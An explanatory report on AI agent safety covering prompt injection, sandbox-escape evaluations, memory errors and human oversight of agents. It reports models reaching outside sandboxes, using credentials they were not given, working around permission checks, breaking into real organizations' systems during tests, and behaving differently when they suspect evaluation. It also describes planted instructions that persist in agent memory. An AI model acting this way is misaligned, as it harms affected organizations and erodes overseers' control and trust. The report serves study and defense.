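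Attackers can usually try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 18% chance of success, ten attempts would have an 86% chance of succeeding at least once. Against Mythos Preview, the attack success rate stayed near zero even after 100 attempts. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that a later model, Claude Mythos 5, had the best result yet on an outside prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan. Anthropic also found Sonnet 5 more resistant than Sonnet 4.6.

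These large gains suggest that choosing a recent, resistant model is one of the most effective precautions. But an attacker who puts instructions on a public page can reach many agents at once. If 10,000 agents read the page and each had a 0.1% chance of following the instructions, about ten would. People who run an older or cheaper model at home may also be much more exposed than the best figures suggest.

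Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of threats in *AgentCanary*. They ran twelve leading models in three harnesses, including OpenClaw, and gave the agents working tools and realistic inboxes, web pages and financial accounts inside a sandbox. The threats came from five sources: the user, outside content, a compromised tool or add-on, contaminated memory, and the agent's own limitations with no attacker involved. A compromised tool is a particular problem because the agent may cause harm by using it even when it follows the user's request exactly.

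The benchmark separately scores whether the outcome was safe, whether the agent recognized the threat, and whether it finished the user's task. This is more informative than a single attack success rate, which would make an agent that uselessly refuses every request look perfectly safe. Li, Wang and colleagues found that agents that avoided harm had often failed to recognize the attack. Some of them may have been safe only by luck, for example because they never reached the harmful step, and might not be safe with a different task or tool. The most damaging attacks worked through long sequences of actions or through stored information, a problem that lasting memory makes worse.

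Kasneci and Kasneci recommend using software outside the model to enforce what an agent is authorized to do, and to block a tool call if it can't trace where the instruction came from. For example, the software could let an agent email only people in its user's address book. The agent then couldn't email the user's files to a stranger, even if a web page persuaded it to try. The rule's main advantage over training is that it doesn't depend on the model's judgment. But it would also stop the agent from emailing a new plumber, and it wouldn't prevent a harmful message to someone in the address book. Kasneci and Kasneci report no measurements of how often such rules stop attacks or how much useful work they block.

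### Actions that nobody asked for

An agent may also do something harmful when it has understood its task and nobody has tried to manipulate it. Chen and colleagues wrote scenarios to test for this, in which the requests are harmless and the tools work correctly. In one, staff at an overwhelmed hospital are waiting for an AI system to summarize patient records. The system can summarize the records itself or upload them to an outside service. Uploading them would be faster, which the staff want, but it is the risky choice because nobody has agreed to share patients' data.

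Chen and colleagues tested 21 models and found that such choices were common, though the rate varied by model and kind of risk. Their results probably don't show how often agents would make these choices at work. In the hospital example, the system describes actions it could take, so a risky answer is only a proposal and no records are sent. Another language model judged the answers, though people checked its judgments.

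Anthropic tests the behavior more directly with an evaluation called Siren, in which agents can carry out the actions. In each scenario, a model gets a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and something outside the sandbox would help it finish (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*). The Chinese news site DoNews gives more details in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026). Siren has 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios. The instructions may stress urgency or ask the model to search thoroughly, but they never tell or allow it to leave the sandbox. A second, hardened sandbox surrounds the weak one, so the model can't affect any real system.

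The results improved sharply during 2026. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the figures Anthropic gave in November. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials (such as passwords or access keys) or files from outside a weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

Other figures from Siren differ because they measure different behavior. The newest models still reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but they seldom used what they found. Siren also counts cases where a model used an outside resource without a reasonable justification. By that stricter measure, 杨 reports 25.8% for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. Sandbox escape rates for two models are therefore comparable only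 if they measure the same behavior.

Anthropic's researchers think training models to respect boundaries may have contributed to the improvement, but they haven't fully determined the cause. The improvement doesn't seem to come from resistance to prompt injection. Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark, but it used outside resources in 39% of the sandbox scenarios. A buyer who asks only about prompt injection could easily miss this problem.

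Models often suspect that they are being tested, which makes all these figures harder to interpret. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic says this makes the model's behavior in real use harder to predict. In separate audits, investigators using tools that read a model's internal activity found that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company barely estimates how much this awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction.

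The 3.1% may be too low, because a model may behave better if a scenario looks like a test. It could also be too high, because a model that treats the scenario as a puzzle may treat leaving the sandbox as the intended solution, or act as if nothing it does there has real consequences. Chen and colleagues found that whether a scenario was presented as real strongly influenced how often models chose risky actions. The drop from 39% to 3.1% is large enough that much of it is probably genuine, but the 3.1% should not be taken as the rate to expect in an office.

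In its September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model worked around safeguards or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single outputs of the model). It did so to finish the user's task, not for a goal of its own. Monitoring found no overtly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception.

That is reassuring about the model's aims, but the rate is less reassuring for long tasks, because an agent may need hundreds of outputs to finish one. If the rate were 0.01% and the events were independent, about 2% of tasks with 200 outputs would include a workaround. The true share is probably lower, since the rate was below 0.01% and workarounds may cluster in a few difficult tasks. A company that runs thousands of long tasks a day should still expect some.

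### Agents that left their tests

In 2026 several developers disclosed that tests of agents' hacking skills had affected real systems. OpenAI reported on July 21 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own records and on July 30 published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which describes three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorized access to an organization's real systems. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* added a fourth case, from January.

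All four of Anthropic's cases happened in tests from the same outside partner. The partner told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. The models may therefore have treated real organizations as part of an exercise. This makes the incidents weaker evidence of bad intentions but no less dangerous, because an agent that wrongly believes its actions have no consequences can do as much damage as one that doesn't care about them.

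The UK AI Security Institute's case is harder to attribute to a mistaken connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did then but no longer does. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organizations.

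The institute's nine in 43 is about 21%, while Anthropic found only four incidents in roughly 481 million transcripts. Neither figure is a good estimate of the risk in everyday use. Anthropic deliberately searched very widely, and an automated first stage found signs of internet access in only 9.2 million of the transcripts. In most of the others, the model probably had no chance to reach a real system. The institute's runs were biased the other way, because they combined a hacking task with open internet access. In both the institute's test and Anthropic's four cases, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that ordinary users get.

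The second stage of Anthropic's search used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts, which raises the possibility of shared blind spots. This stage found all four known incidents again, so it can detect similar cases, but it is less certain that it would notice subtler ones.

### Narrow permissions and sandboxes

*AgentCanary* separates the five ways a danger can enter an agent from the seven kinds of harm that can result. The same harm can follow from several kinds of entry, which gives narrow permissions a big advantage over most other remedies. An agent that can't make payments can't pay the wrong person, whether the cause would have been a mistake, a hidden instruction or the model's own initiative. Training against prompt injection helps only with hidden instructions.

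For most errands, narrow permissions are easy to describe. An agent that schedules appointments needs to read a calendar and change bookings, but not to read email or use a bank card. Its permissions can also expire when the errand is over. The argument for narrow permissions rests mainly on the logic that an agent can't do harm with a tool it doesn't have. But people often give an agent their own login because it is quicker, and how much harm narrow permissions prevent depends on how often people grant more access than a task needs.

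A sandbox sets a boundary around everything the agent does, including actions the developer didn't think to forbid. It is especially useful when an agent writes and runs its own programs, because no list of permitted tools can cover everything a program might do. The incidents of 2026 show that a sandbox protects only as well as it is built and configured. Anthropic's four cases involved a connection that should not have existed. They are a reason to test a sandbox before putting an agent in it, but they are weak evidence of how well a correctly configured one works. OpenAI's case is more troubling because its models broke out of an environment that was meant to be isolated.

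*Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Live-System Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic introduced hardened sandboxes, real-time monitoring and stricter controls on training after these incidents. Such incidents were already rare, so it would take a long time without new ones to show that these measures work. Siren can show sooner whether they work, because it deliberately creates opportunities for such incidents.

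The Siren study tested three additions to the weakened sandboxes. The first was an instruction telling the model what kind of sandbox it was in, what it was allowed to access, and to stop and report if it lacked a permission. This reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by 68% to 96%, and the rate for the newest models fell to about 2% or less. The second was a tool for reporting flaws in the sandbox, and the third was Anthropic's "auto mode", which checks whether an action fits the user's intentions before running it.

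With all three measures in place, five of the models tested never used outside resources without justification, and Mythos 5 did so in 0.1% of scenarios. The Mythos 5 result is the most convincing because the same model's rate was 25.8% without the measures. The zeros are less conclusive. By the rule of three, zero cases in 1,700 independent scenarios would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.18%, and these scenarios shared only 26 sandboxes, so they weren't fully independent. Anthropic also cautions that the figures are not rates for real use and that the measures can't replace a properly configured and patched sandbox.

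The benefit of written rules is somewhat surprising, since Chen and colleagues found that safety prompts had unstable or small effects. The two studies used different models and scenarios, which may explain much of the difference. Siren's instructions may also have worked better because they were specific. They named the boundary and gave the model something acceptable to do when it got stuck. A general reminder to be safe may not help a model decide whether a particular file is off limits.

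The workarounds seen in the monitoring of Mythos 5.1 were attempts to finish the user's task, so an agent that is blocked and has no permitted alternative may look for a way around the restriction. A developer who removes a permission should therefore tell the agent that the limit is intentional and give it a way to report that it can't finish. The harness still has to block the action, because a written rule can drop out of the context window, as Yue's apparently did.

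## How lasting memory changes what can go wrong

Lasting memory can preserve an instruction that would otherwise drop out of the context window, as Yue's apparently did. But it can also preserve mistakes. An agent that stores a misunderstanding may act on it for months, in tasks unrelated to the original conversation, whereas an agent without lasting memory would start afresh in its next conversation.

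### What memory adds

AgentClinic, the benchmark of simulated consultations that Liu, Carrero and colleagues used to test OpenManus, also gives some idea of how much memory helps. It tests whether a model can gather the facts it needs for a diagnosis. In *AgentClinic*, Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4 was right in 52% of cases with 20 turns and only 25% with ten.

The researchers also gave the models a notebook they could write in and edit, which carried over from one case to the next. Each case is a new patient, so the useful notes are presumably general lessons, such as which test to order earlier. With the notebook, Llama 3's accuracy rose by 19.7 percentage points to 41.1%. That is a relative gain of 92%, which looks large partly because the model started from only about 21%. Claude 3.5 also did best with the notebook, at 56.1%, but GPT-3.5 got worse with every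 tool the researchers tried. Llama 3 also reached 41.1% with a tool that made it reflect on its own reasoning, so extra reasoning may explain some of the notebook's benefit.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, but a newer one, Claude Fable 5, also benefited from notes when playing Slay the Spire. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a small 2026 model, Qwen3.5-9B, on everyday requests from users with several earlier sessions. AI judges rated the answers for helpfulness from 0 to 3, and the average was 0.94 without any history and between 1.68 and 1.82 with it, depending on which of six memory systems supplied the records. The model declined all or part of the request in 53% of its answers without history and in 10% or less with it. The share of tasks it completed rose much less, from 12.8% to between 13.5% and 20.1%. The researchers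 designed these tasks to test privacy, so they are only a rough guide to what memory adds.

### The life of an entry

Suppose that in February a woman named Dana asks her personal agent for a dinner menu without nuts, because her guest Sam is allergic to them. The example is invented, but the steps are typical:

1. After the session, a model reads the conversation and picks out facts worth keeping. It writes "Dana is allergic to nuts", confusing Dana with her guest.
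2. The memory system stores the entry, perhaps with a date and links to related entries. Later it may merge the entry into a summary of Dana's diet.
3. In September, Dana asks the agent to register her at a new clinic. The harness searches the memory for anything relevant and finds the allergy.
4. The harness copies the entry into the context window, and the model ticks "nuts" on the clinic's form.
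5. Dana notices and tells the agent that she has no allergies. The system now has to find the old entry, and any summary that includes it, and replace or delete them. The clinic's copy of the form stays wrong until someone contacts the clinic.

According to *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT may save a memory at any turn of a conversation, while Claude does so at the end of a session. Many assistants skip the search in step 3 and instead put the whole list of saved facts into every new conversation.

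The model in step 4 used the information it had sensibly. Nothing in the entry showed that it came from a misreading, and the conversation that could have revealed the mistake was seven months old. Kasneci and Kasneci call such memories "silently authoritative" because the system reuses a passing remark as if it were established knowledge.

A small chance of a bad entry therefore grows over time. If each session has a 1% chance of leaving one, and the sessions are independent, the chance of at least one bad entry after *n* sessions is

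1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is about 63% for 100 sessions. An agent without lasting memory may misunderstand its users just as often, but each misunderstanding affects only one session. With memory, session 101 has a 63% chance of starting with at least one bad entry.

That assumes nobody removes bad entries. If each bad entry had a 10% chance of being removed per session, the chance that the memory contained one would level off at just under 10%, so even fairly unreliable correction helps a lot. Real sessions aren't independent, since a user who often talks about relatives is likely to cause the same confusion repeatedly. A bad entry also does no harm until the harness retrieves it.

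### False entries

In tests, memory systems make mistakes much more often than 1% of the time. In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) generated long conversations between an assistant and 20 invented users, and marked about 15,000 facts that a memory system should store. They checked the stored entries as well as the final answers, because a wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the system stored a fact wrongly, failed to update it or misread it.

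None of the five systems whose memory entries could be inspected had an accuracy above 62%. Entries that matched a marked fact were more accurate, at 86% to 92%, so many of the errors were in entries about other things. The systems also missed marked facts, and only one, MemOS, stored more than half of them.

The conversations included false remarks that the assistant made and the user never confirmed. MemOS stored more than half of these, and another system, Memobase, stored about a fifth. But MemOS also captured 74% of the marked facts, and Memobase only 15%. A system that stores more will usually store more facts and more errors, so a buyer who compares only accuracy might choose one that stores very little. These systems date from 2025, and GPT-4o graded the entries, so the exact figures matter less than the trade-off.

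### Outdated entries

Other entries are true at first and become wrong later. These are particularly difficult to handle when the user never says directly that the old entry no longer holds. In an example from *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a user says they cycle to work, mentions months later that they have broken a leg, and then asks for a commuting plan. An agent that retrieves only the older remark will recommend cycling.

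Chao and colleagues wrote 400 such scenarios and asked three kinds of question about each. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 55.2% of the time, and GPT-5.4 only 15.7%. Google and OpenAI have since released better models, but the differences between the kinds of question are still informative. In scenarios where both remarks were about the same fact, such as the user's home city, Gemini recognized 92% of the changes when asked about them directly. When a question assumed that the old fact was still true, Gemini challenged the assumption only 30% of the time. People's requests often contain such assumptions, so an agent may seem up to date when its user checks and still act on old information.

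Even an explicit correction can fail if the old entry stays beside it. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two small models four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers were newer. When one statement gave the current fact and the other three were unrelated, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. The researchers then replaced one unrelated statement with an outdated version of the fact. Accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, and in every new error the model gave the outdated version.

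This result may exaggerate the problem, because the "current" facts were invented and the outdated ones often matched what the models had learned in training. For example, the newer statement named Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, while the older one named Beaumarchais, the real author. A model has no such prior knowledge about Dana's allergies. Still, adding "Dana has no allergies" to her file without removing the old entry is a poor way to correct it.

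### Private details in the wrong setting

A memory can be accurate and still cause harm if it turns up in the wrong place. Researchers often judge this by contextual integrity, which *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) explains as the idea that information should flow in ways that suit people's roles, the purpose and the prevailing norms. A patient may want a clinic to know about a disability but not want it mentioned in a letter to a landlord. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) compares the problem to a message reaching an audience it wasn't written for, except that with memory the second audience comes later.

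Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on 200 requests where the memory held personal facts from an unrelated part of the user's life. These facts distorted the median model's answers in 53% of cases. In another 200 cases, the question was factual but the memory recorded the user's beliefs. The median model's answers leaned inappropriately towards those beliefs in 97% of these cases. The researchers had searched for cases that made models fail, so the results show a widespread weakness but don't measure how often it affects ordinary users.

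Yang, Yang and colleagues studied private facts that no single session reveals. Suppose a user asks the agent to note the date of an appointment and mentions the booking code in another session. Later the agent reads a public directory that lists that code under a counseling program at a named clinic. Each piece is harmless, but together they show that the user is going to counseling. The agent might then mention this in a packing list that someone else will see.

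The benchmark, MemJoin, has 288 cases of this kind. The researchers counted a disclosure when the agent stated the complete private fact in at least two of three attempts. The agent did so in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system, although it was instructed not to volunteer private facts that the task didn't need. When the model received the full text of every session instead, the rate was 22.9%.

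LangMem had the lowest disclosure rate, mainly because it often failed to pass all the details to the model. When every detail reached the model, the model disclosed the fact in 13.8% of answers, about as often as with A-Mem, the system with the highest overall rate. LangMem's answers were also the least helpful among the six systems.

### Planted text that lasts

Without lasting memory, the effect of a prompt injection normally ends with the session. An agent tricked into forwarding an invoice to a stranger might do so only once. But if the memory system stores the planted instruction as the user's preference, the agent might forward every later invoice too.

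*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, November 2026) measured how long such effects last. The benchmark has 155 sequences of sessions in four areas: office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. In each, planted text appears once in something the agent reads, and the agent then carries on with ordinary tasks. The researchers ran five memory systems with the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The table gives the results for 93 sequences that each stay within one area, using planted text that the researchers had not adapted to any memory system.

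| Memory system | Sequences where the system stored the text | Later tasks where the text came back | Later tasks where the agent acted on it | Sequences with at least one such task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 99% | 90% | 21% | 46% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 39% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 25% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 17% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 15% |

Four of the five systems nearly always stored some version of the text, so most of the difference between those four arose after storage. Graphiti stored it as often as A-Mem did but retrieved it about a third as often. In one run the researchers inspected, Graphiti had kept the whole text, but its search returned only short facts that left out the instruction. Letta's last two figures are close, which suggests that once the text took hold, it affected most later tasks.

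When the researchers adapted the text to each memory system, the share of sequences with at least one affected task rose to between 30% for Graphiti and 71% for A-Mem. A long harmless history had the opposite effect. In a separate set of sequences that began with about 50 ordinary conversations, the agent acted on the text in 0% of later tasks with Letta and 5.3% with Memora, the highest rate. Still, 45% of these sequences with Memora had at least one affected task, because small rates per task add up over a sequence.

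Unlike MemoryDojo, which compares memory systems, AgentCanary compares models. In 104 of its tasks, Li, Wang and colleagues gave the agent an already contaminated memory and a request that looked harmless. With OpenClaw as the harness, the share of unsafe outcomes ranged from 3.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 67.3% for GLM-4.7-Flash, and ten of the twelve models exceeded 35%. Claude Opus 4.6 also graded all the runs, including its own. The grading drew on records of what each agent did to the system, which should limit any favoritism.

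Averaged over the models, 42% of the memory tasks ended unsafely, compared with 9% of the tasks where the harmful instruction was in outside content such as an email. GPT-5.4 caused harm in 38.5% of the memory tasks, but almost never when the instruction was in an ordinary page or message. Li, Wang and colleagues think agents examine their own memory less critically than new material. That is plausible, although the two sets of tasks differed in other ways. The memory rates also apply only once memory is contaminated, so the overall risk depends on how often the memory system stores harmful text.

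### Why one-session tests miss these failures

An error in memory usually starts in one session and causes harm in another. A tester would have to compare Dana's February and September sessions to find the mistake, because the first shows a good menu without nuts and the second shows the agent filling in a form that matches its records.

In MemJoin's cases, the researchers confirmed that no single session revealed the private fact, so a filter that checked each conversation separately for sensitive statements could approve all of them.

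MemoryDojo shows how much a one-session test can miss. With the adapted text, the agent acted on the instruction in the session where it first read it in only 4% of Graphiti's sequences and 10% of Mem0's. But the text affected at least one later task in 30% of Graphiti's sequences and 40% of Mem0's. Over long use, later sessions give the text more chances to work. In AgentCanary, too, unsafe outcomes averaged about 35% for harmful requests made in a single session and 51% when the harmful goal was spread over several sessions.

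Tests that start with an empty memory can also overstate a risk, since a long history made the planted text less effective. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend judging systems over whole series of interactions, under realistic conditions. This means filling the memory with months of ordinary material, running tasks in sequence and checking the stored entries along the way. This takes more work than testing one session at a time, and testers have to repeat it when the memory system changes, even if the model stays the same.

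### Controls over writing, keeping, retrieving and deleting

The control with the best evidence is revising old entries when new information arrives. Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMem, that compares each new fact with the entries it might affect and classifies those entries as current, outdated, replaced or uncertain. With GPT-4o-mini as its model, CUPMem scored 68.0% on STALE. The same model scored 8.7% when it received the conversations directly, and between 5.1% and 17.8% with five existing memory systems. The best of those five often found the old entry when new information arrived, but marked for updating only 3.3% of the entries it found.

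This is a large improvement, though the same team designed both the prototype and the benchmark. The model improved mostly at recognizing changes when asked directly and at pointing out when a question assumed an outdated fact. When it had to apply a change without any hint, it succeeded in only 32% to 43% of cases, a lower rate than Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved without the prototype.

Simpler checks could help with false entries. The system could record who said something, when and about whom, and ask the user to confirm facts about health or money before storing them. "Dana said on February 12 that Sam is allergic to nuts" is much harder to misapply than "allergic to nuts". HaluMem didn't test either measure, so their benefit is a reasonable guess. Kasneci and Kasneci also suggest suspending memory updates when an interaction starts to look risky. But checks at this stage can't catch every harmful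 entry, because some become harmful only in combination with later ones.

*When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) warns that keeping memory entries too long preserves outdated or sensitive information, while deleting them too early can remove context the agent needs to act safely. An entry about a real allergy should probably never expire, but a delivery address could need confirmation after a year.

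The evidence favors retrieving less from memory. When Poikarayil and colleagues increased the retrieved text from 64 to 512 tokens, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 45% to 32%, even though the text always included the current fact. They recommend retiring outdated entries or marking them as inactive. In MemJoin, disclosures ranged from 5.9% to 13.9% when retrieval was limited to five entries, compared with 6.6% to 17.7% when the model received the whole memory. The reduction is modest, and the remaining disclosures happened despite the written instruction about private facts.

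Any such limit also needs a test of whether the agent still uses relevant memories well. Among the models Pulipaka and colleagues tested, GPT-5.2 misused memories least, but Claude Opus 4.5 was best at using relevant ones.

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues leave testing defenses against planted text to future work. Graphiti's low rates suggest that the design of retrieval can help against planted text without ruining the memory. After the long history, Graphiti still correctly answered 70% of questions about the user's earlier conversations, in the middle of the range for the five systems. Narrow permissions also still limit what the agent can do, whatever text a memory entry contains.

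Deleting a memory entry is difficult because the system may have copied its text into other entries. In MemoryDojo, planted text sometimes came back in a later task. In 18% to 40% of those cases, depending on the memory system, at least some of the text came from copies made after the original session. Deleting only the original entry would have left those copies in place. A system therefore needs to record which entries it derived from which others. Deletion also can't take back anything the agent has already told someone.

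*When Should LLM Agents Forget?* recommends making both retention and deletion auditable and, where possible, reversible. Reversibility helps when an agent deletes something by mistake, such as the record of a real allergy, but it is less suitable for private details, because data that can be restored still exists. A short recovery period followed by permanent removal would be a reasonable compromise.

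A buyer can check much of this by telling the agent a harmless false fact, such as an invented nut allergy. After the agent has planned a few meals, the buyer can correct the fact and then ask for a menu several sessions later. Asking the agent whether it remembers the correction isn't enough, because the models in STALE often recognized a change when asked but then failed to act on it.

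## Human approval, records and responsibility

Narrow permissions, sandboxes and memory controls limit the damage an agent can do, but a useful agent can still make harmful mistakes within its permissions. Whoever deploys it therefore has to decide when a person checks its actions, what evidence to keep, and who is responsible for the harm if a check fails.

### Four ways to supervise an agent

A deployer can have people approve every action, approve only the consequential ones, review a sample afterwards, or step in when an alarm goes off.

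| Method | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | The most staff time, and a delay at every step | Errors that a tired reviewer approves |
| Approve consequential actions | Work to decide which actions count, and some delay | Harm from actions that seemed minor |
| Review a sample afterwards | Little time and no delay | Most individual errors; it finds the rest too late to prevent them |
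| Act on alarms | Work to build and tune the alarms, and time spent on false ones | Errors that look like normal work |

Requiring approval only for consequential actions works if someone chooses those actions well. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and for unusual ones, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can add limits, such as a maximum price. The guide describes CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, which can read files freely but by default needs approval to edit them, run commands or make network requests. CodeBuddy also describes complicated commands in plain language, because people can't judge a command they don't understand.

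IMDA suggests setting alarms for events such as attempted unauthorized access or several failed tool calls. A serious alarm can halt the agent until someone reviews the alarm. If an action needs approval and no reviewer is available, the system should refuse it by default. But an agent that opens the wrong patient's record with a valid login would trigger neither of those alarms.

### Two hundred actions a day

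Suppose an office agent takes 200 actions a day, 1% of them are wrong, and staff review a random 10% of all actions the next morning. The agent makes about two errors a day, or ten in a five-day week. Reviewers would find an average of one of those ten, even if they recognized every error they saw. In about 35% of weeks (0.9¹⁰), they would see none. If they recognized only half of the errors they saw, they would find an average of one every two weeks.

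The sample is much better at measuring the error rate. After 100 days, staff would have reviewed 2,000 actions and found about 20 errors, which would put the true rate between roughly 0.6% and 1.5%. That estimate would help the office decide whether to keep using the agent, but it wouldn't recover a payment already sent to the wrong supplier.

The same effort could prevent more harm. If ten of the 200 actions are payments or messages to customers, staff could check and approve those ten before the agent carries them out, and sample ten of the other 190. They would still check 20 actions a day, but would find errors in routine work about half as often.

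When errors are rare, most alarms can be false. Suppose there are 2 wrong actions and 198 correct ones on an average day, and an alarm goes off for 90% of the wrong actions and 5% of the correct ones. It would flag an average of 1.8 wrong actions and 9.9 correct ones a day, so about 85% of the alarms would be false, and staff might soon stop taking them seriously.

Requiring a person to approve each of the 200 actions could in principle stop both errors. At 30 seconds each, this would take 100 minutes a day, compared with ten minutes for the sample. The result would also depend on whether the reviewer was still reading carefully by the 150th request.

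### How people supervise agents in practice

The largest body of evidence comes from coding. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed use of Claude Code, its coding agent, which at the time asked users for approval of each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%.

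Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but interruptions are an imperfect measure of vigilance. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months may also differ from other users in ways unrelated to experience.

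The company also examined about a million tool calls that its customers' agents made. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of them. This share was 87% for the simplest tasks but only 67% for complex ones, so supervision was less common where mistakes are probably harder to spot. Only 0.8% of the actions seemed irreversible. At that rate, an agent taking 200 actions a day would take one or two irreversible ones, few enough for a person to approve each carefully. But Claude classified the tool calls, without access to any later review in customers' own systems. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, so an agent that answers customers' emails could have a much higher share of irreversible actions.

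Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97% of permission requests. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if only 1% were bad. Researchers would have to plant dangerous requests to find out whether people notice them.

Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. During a coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, the automated check that also helped in the Siren tests, blocked 89% of the same commands.

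People refused only six of the dangerous commands that auto mode would have allowed. Requiring both checks would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%, and 110 would still have passed.

The testers had less reason to be careful than a programmer at work, because they were using a test environment and had none of their own projects at risk. Anthropic also benefits if customers let its agents run longer. But the testers caught so few of the commands that someone who caught three times as many would still have missed most of them. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

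The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they think harder about a few large decisions than about hundreds of small ones. Some users probably just preferred another approach, so the figure doesn't measure how well people catch danger.

### Reviewers who trust the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, found that it can affect experts who have time to think. The 44 physicians in the trial had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The researchers randomly divided them into two groups and gave everyone six written cases. One group could consult sound advice from ChatGPT, while the other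 group's advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases.

Physicians given sound AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Using the advice was optional, but NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants did. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether physicians did worse with flawed advice than they would have with none.

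A system's errors can mislead people more once they trust it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers. A real product that was wrong 30% of the time would probably lose its users' trust, so these figures don't predict accuracy in a clinic.

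A better-designed approval screen can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians assessed six cases, with errors in three of ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy on a benchmark and a colored rating of each recommendation, which the researchers derived from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, but the 95% confidence interval was 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be small. The rating might mislead people if all three models made the same error.

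Not every study finds that doctors defer to AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes from real consultations with and without the chatbot's help. An automated classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, which is good evidence that the doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot. But the comparison included no planted errors, so it doesn't show how often the doctors would have caught one.

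IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they decide, since few rejections or very fast decisions may mean reviewers have stopped reading the requests. These measures are easy to collect but ambiguous, because a good agent also gives reviewers little to reject. An employer could get clearer evidence by occasionally inserting a harmless test request that the reviewer should refuse.

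### What an action record should contain

Suppose the dentist agent's log contains only the line "appointment changed". If the patient then misses the appointment, nobody can tell whether the agent chose the wrong day, the clinic changed the booking later or the patient misread the message. A useful record would contain, for each action:

- the time, the agent's own identity, the version of its model and harness, and the account it used
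- the request or standing permission behind the action, with its limits
- the exact tool call and the result, including any error
- the documents and memory entries that went into the decision, and where they came from
- who approved the action, when, and what they saw on the screen
- any later correction or reversal

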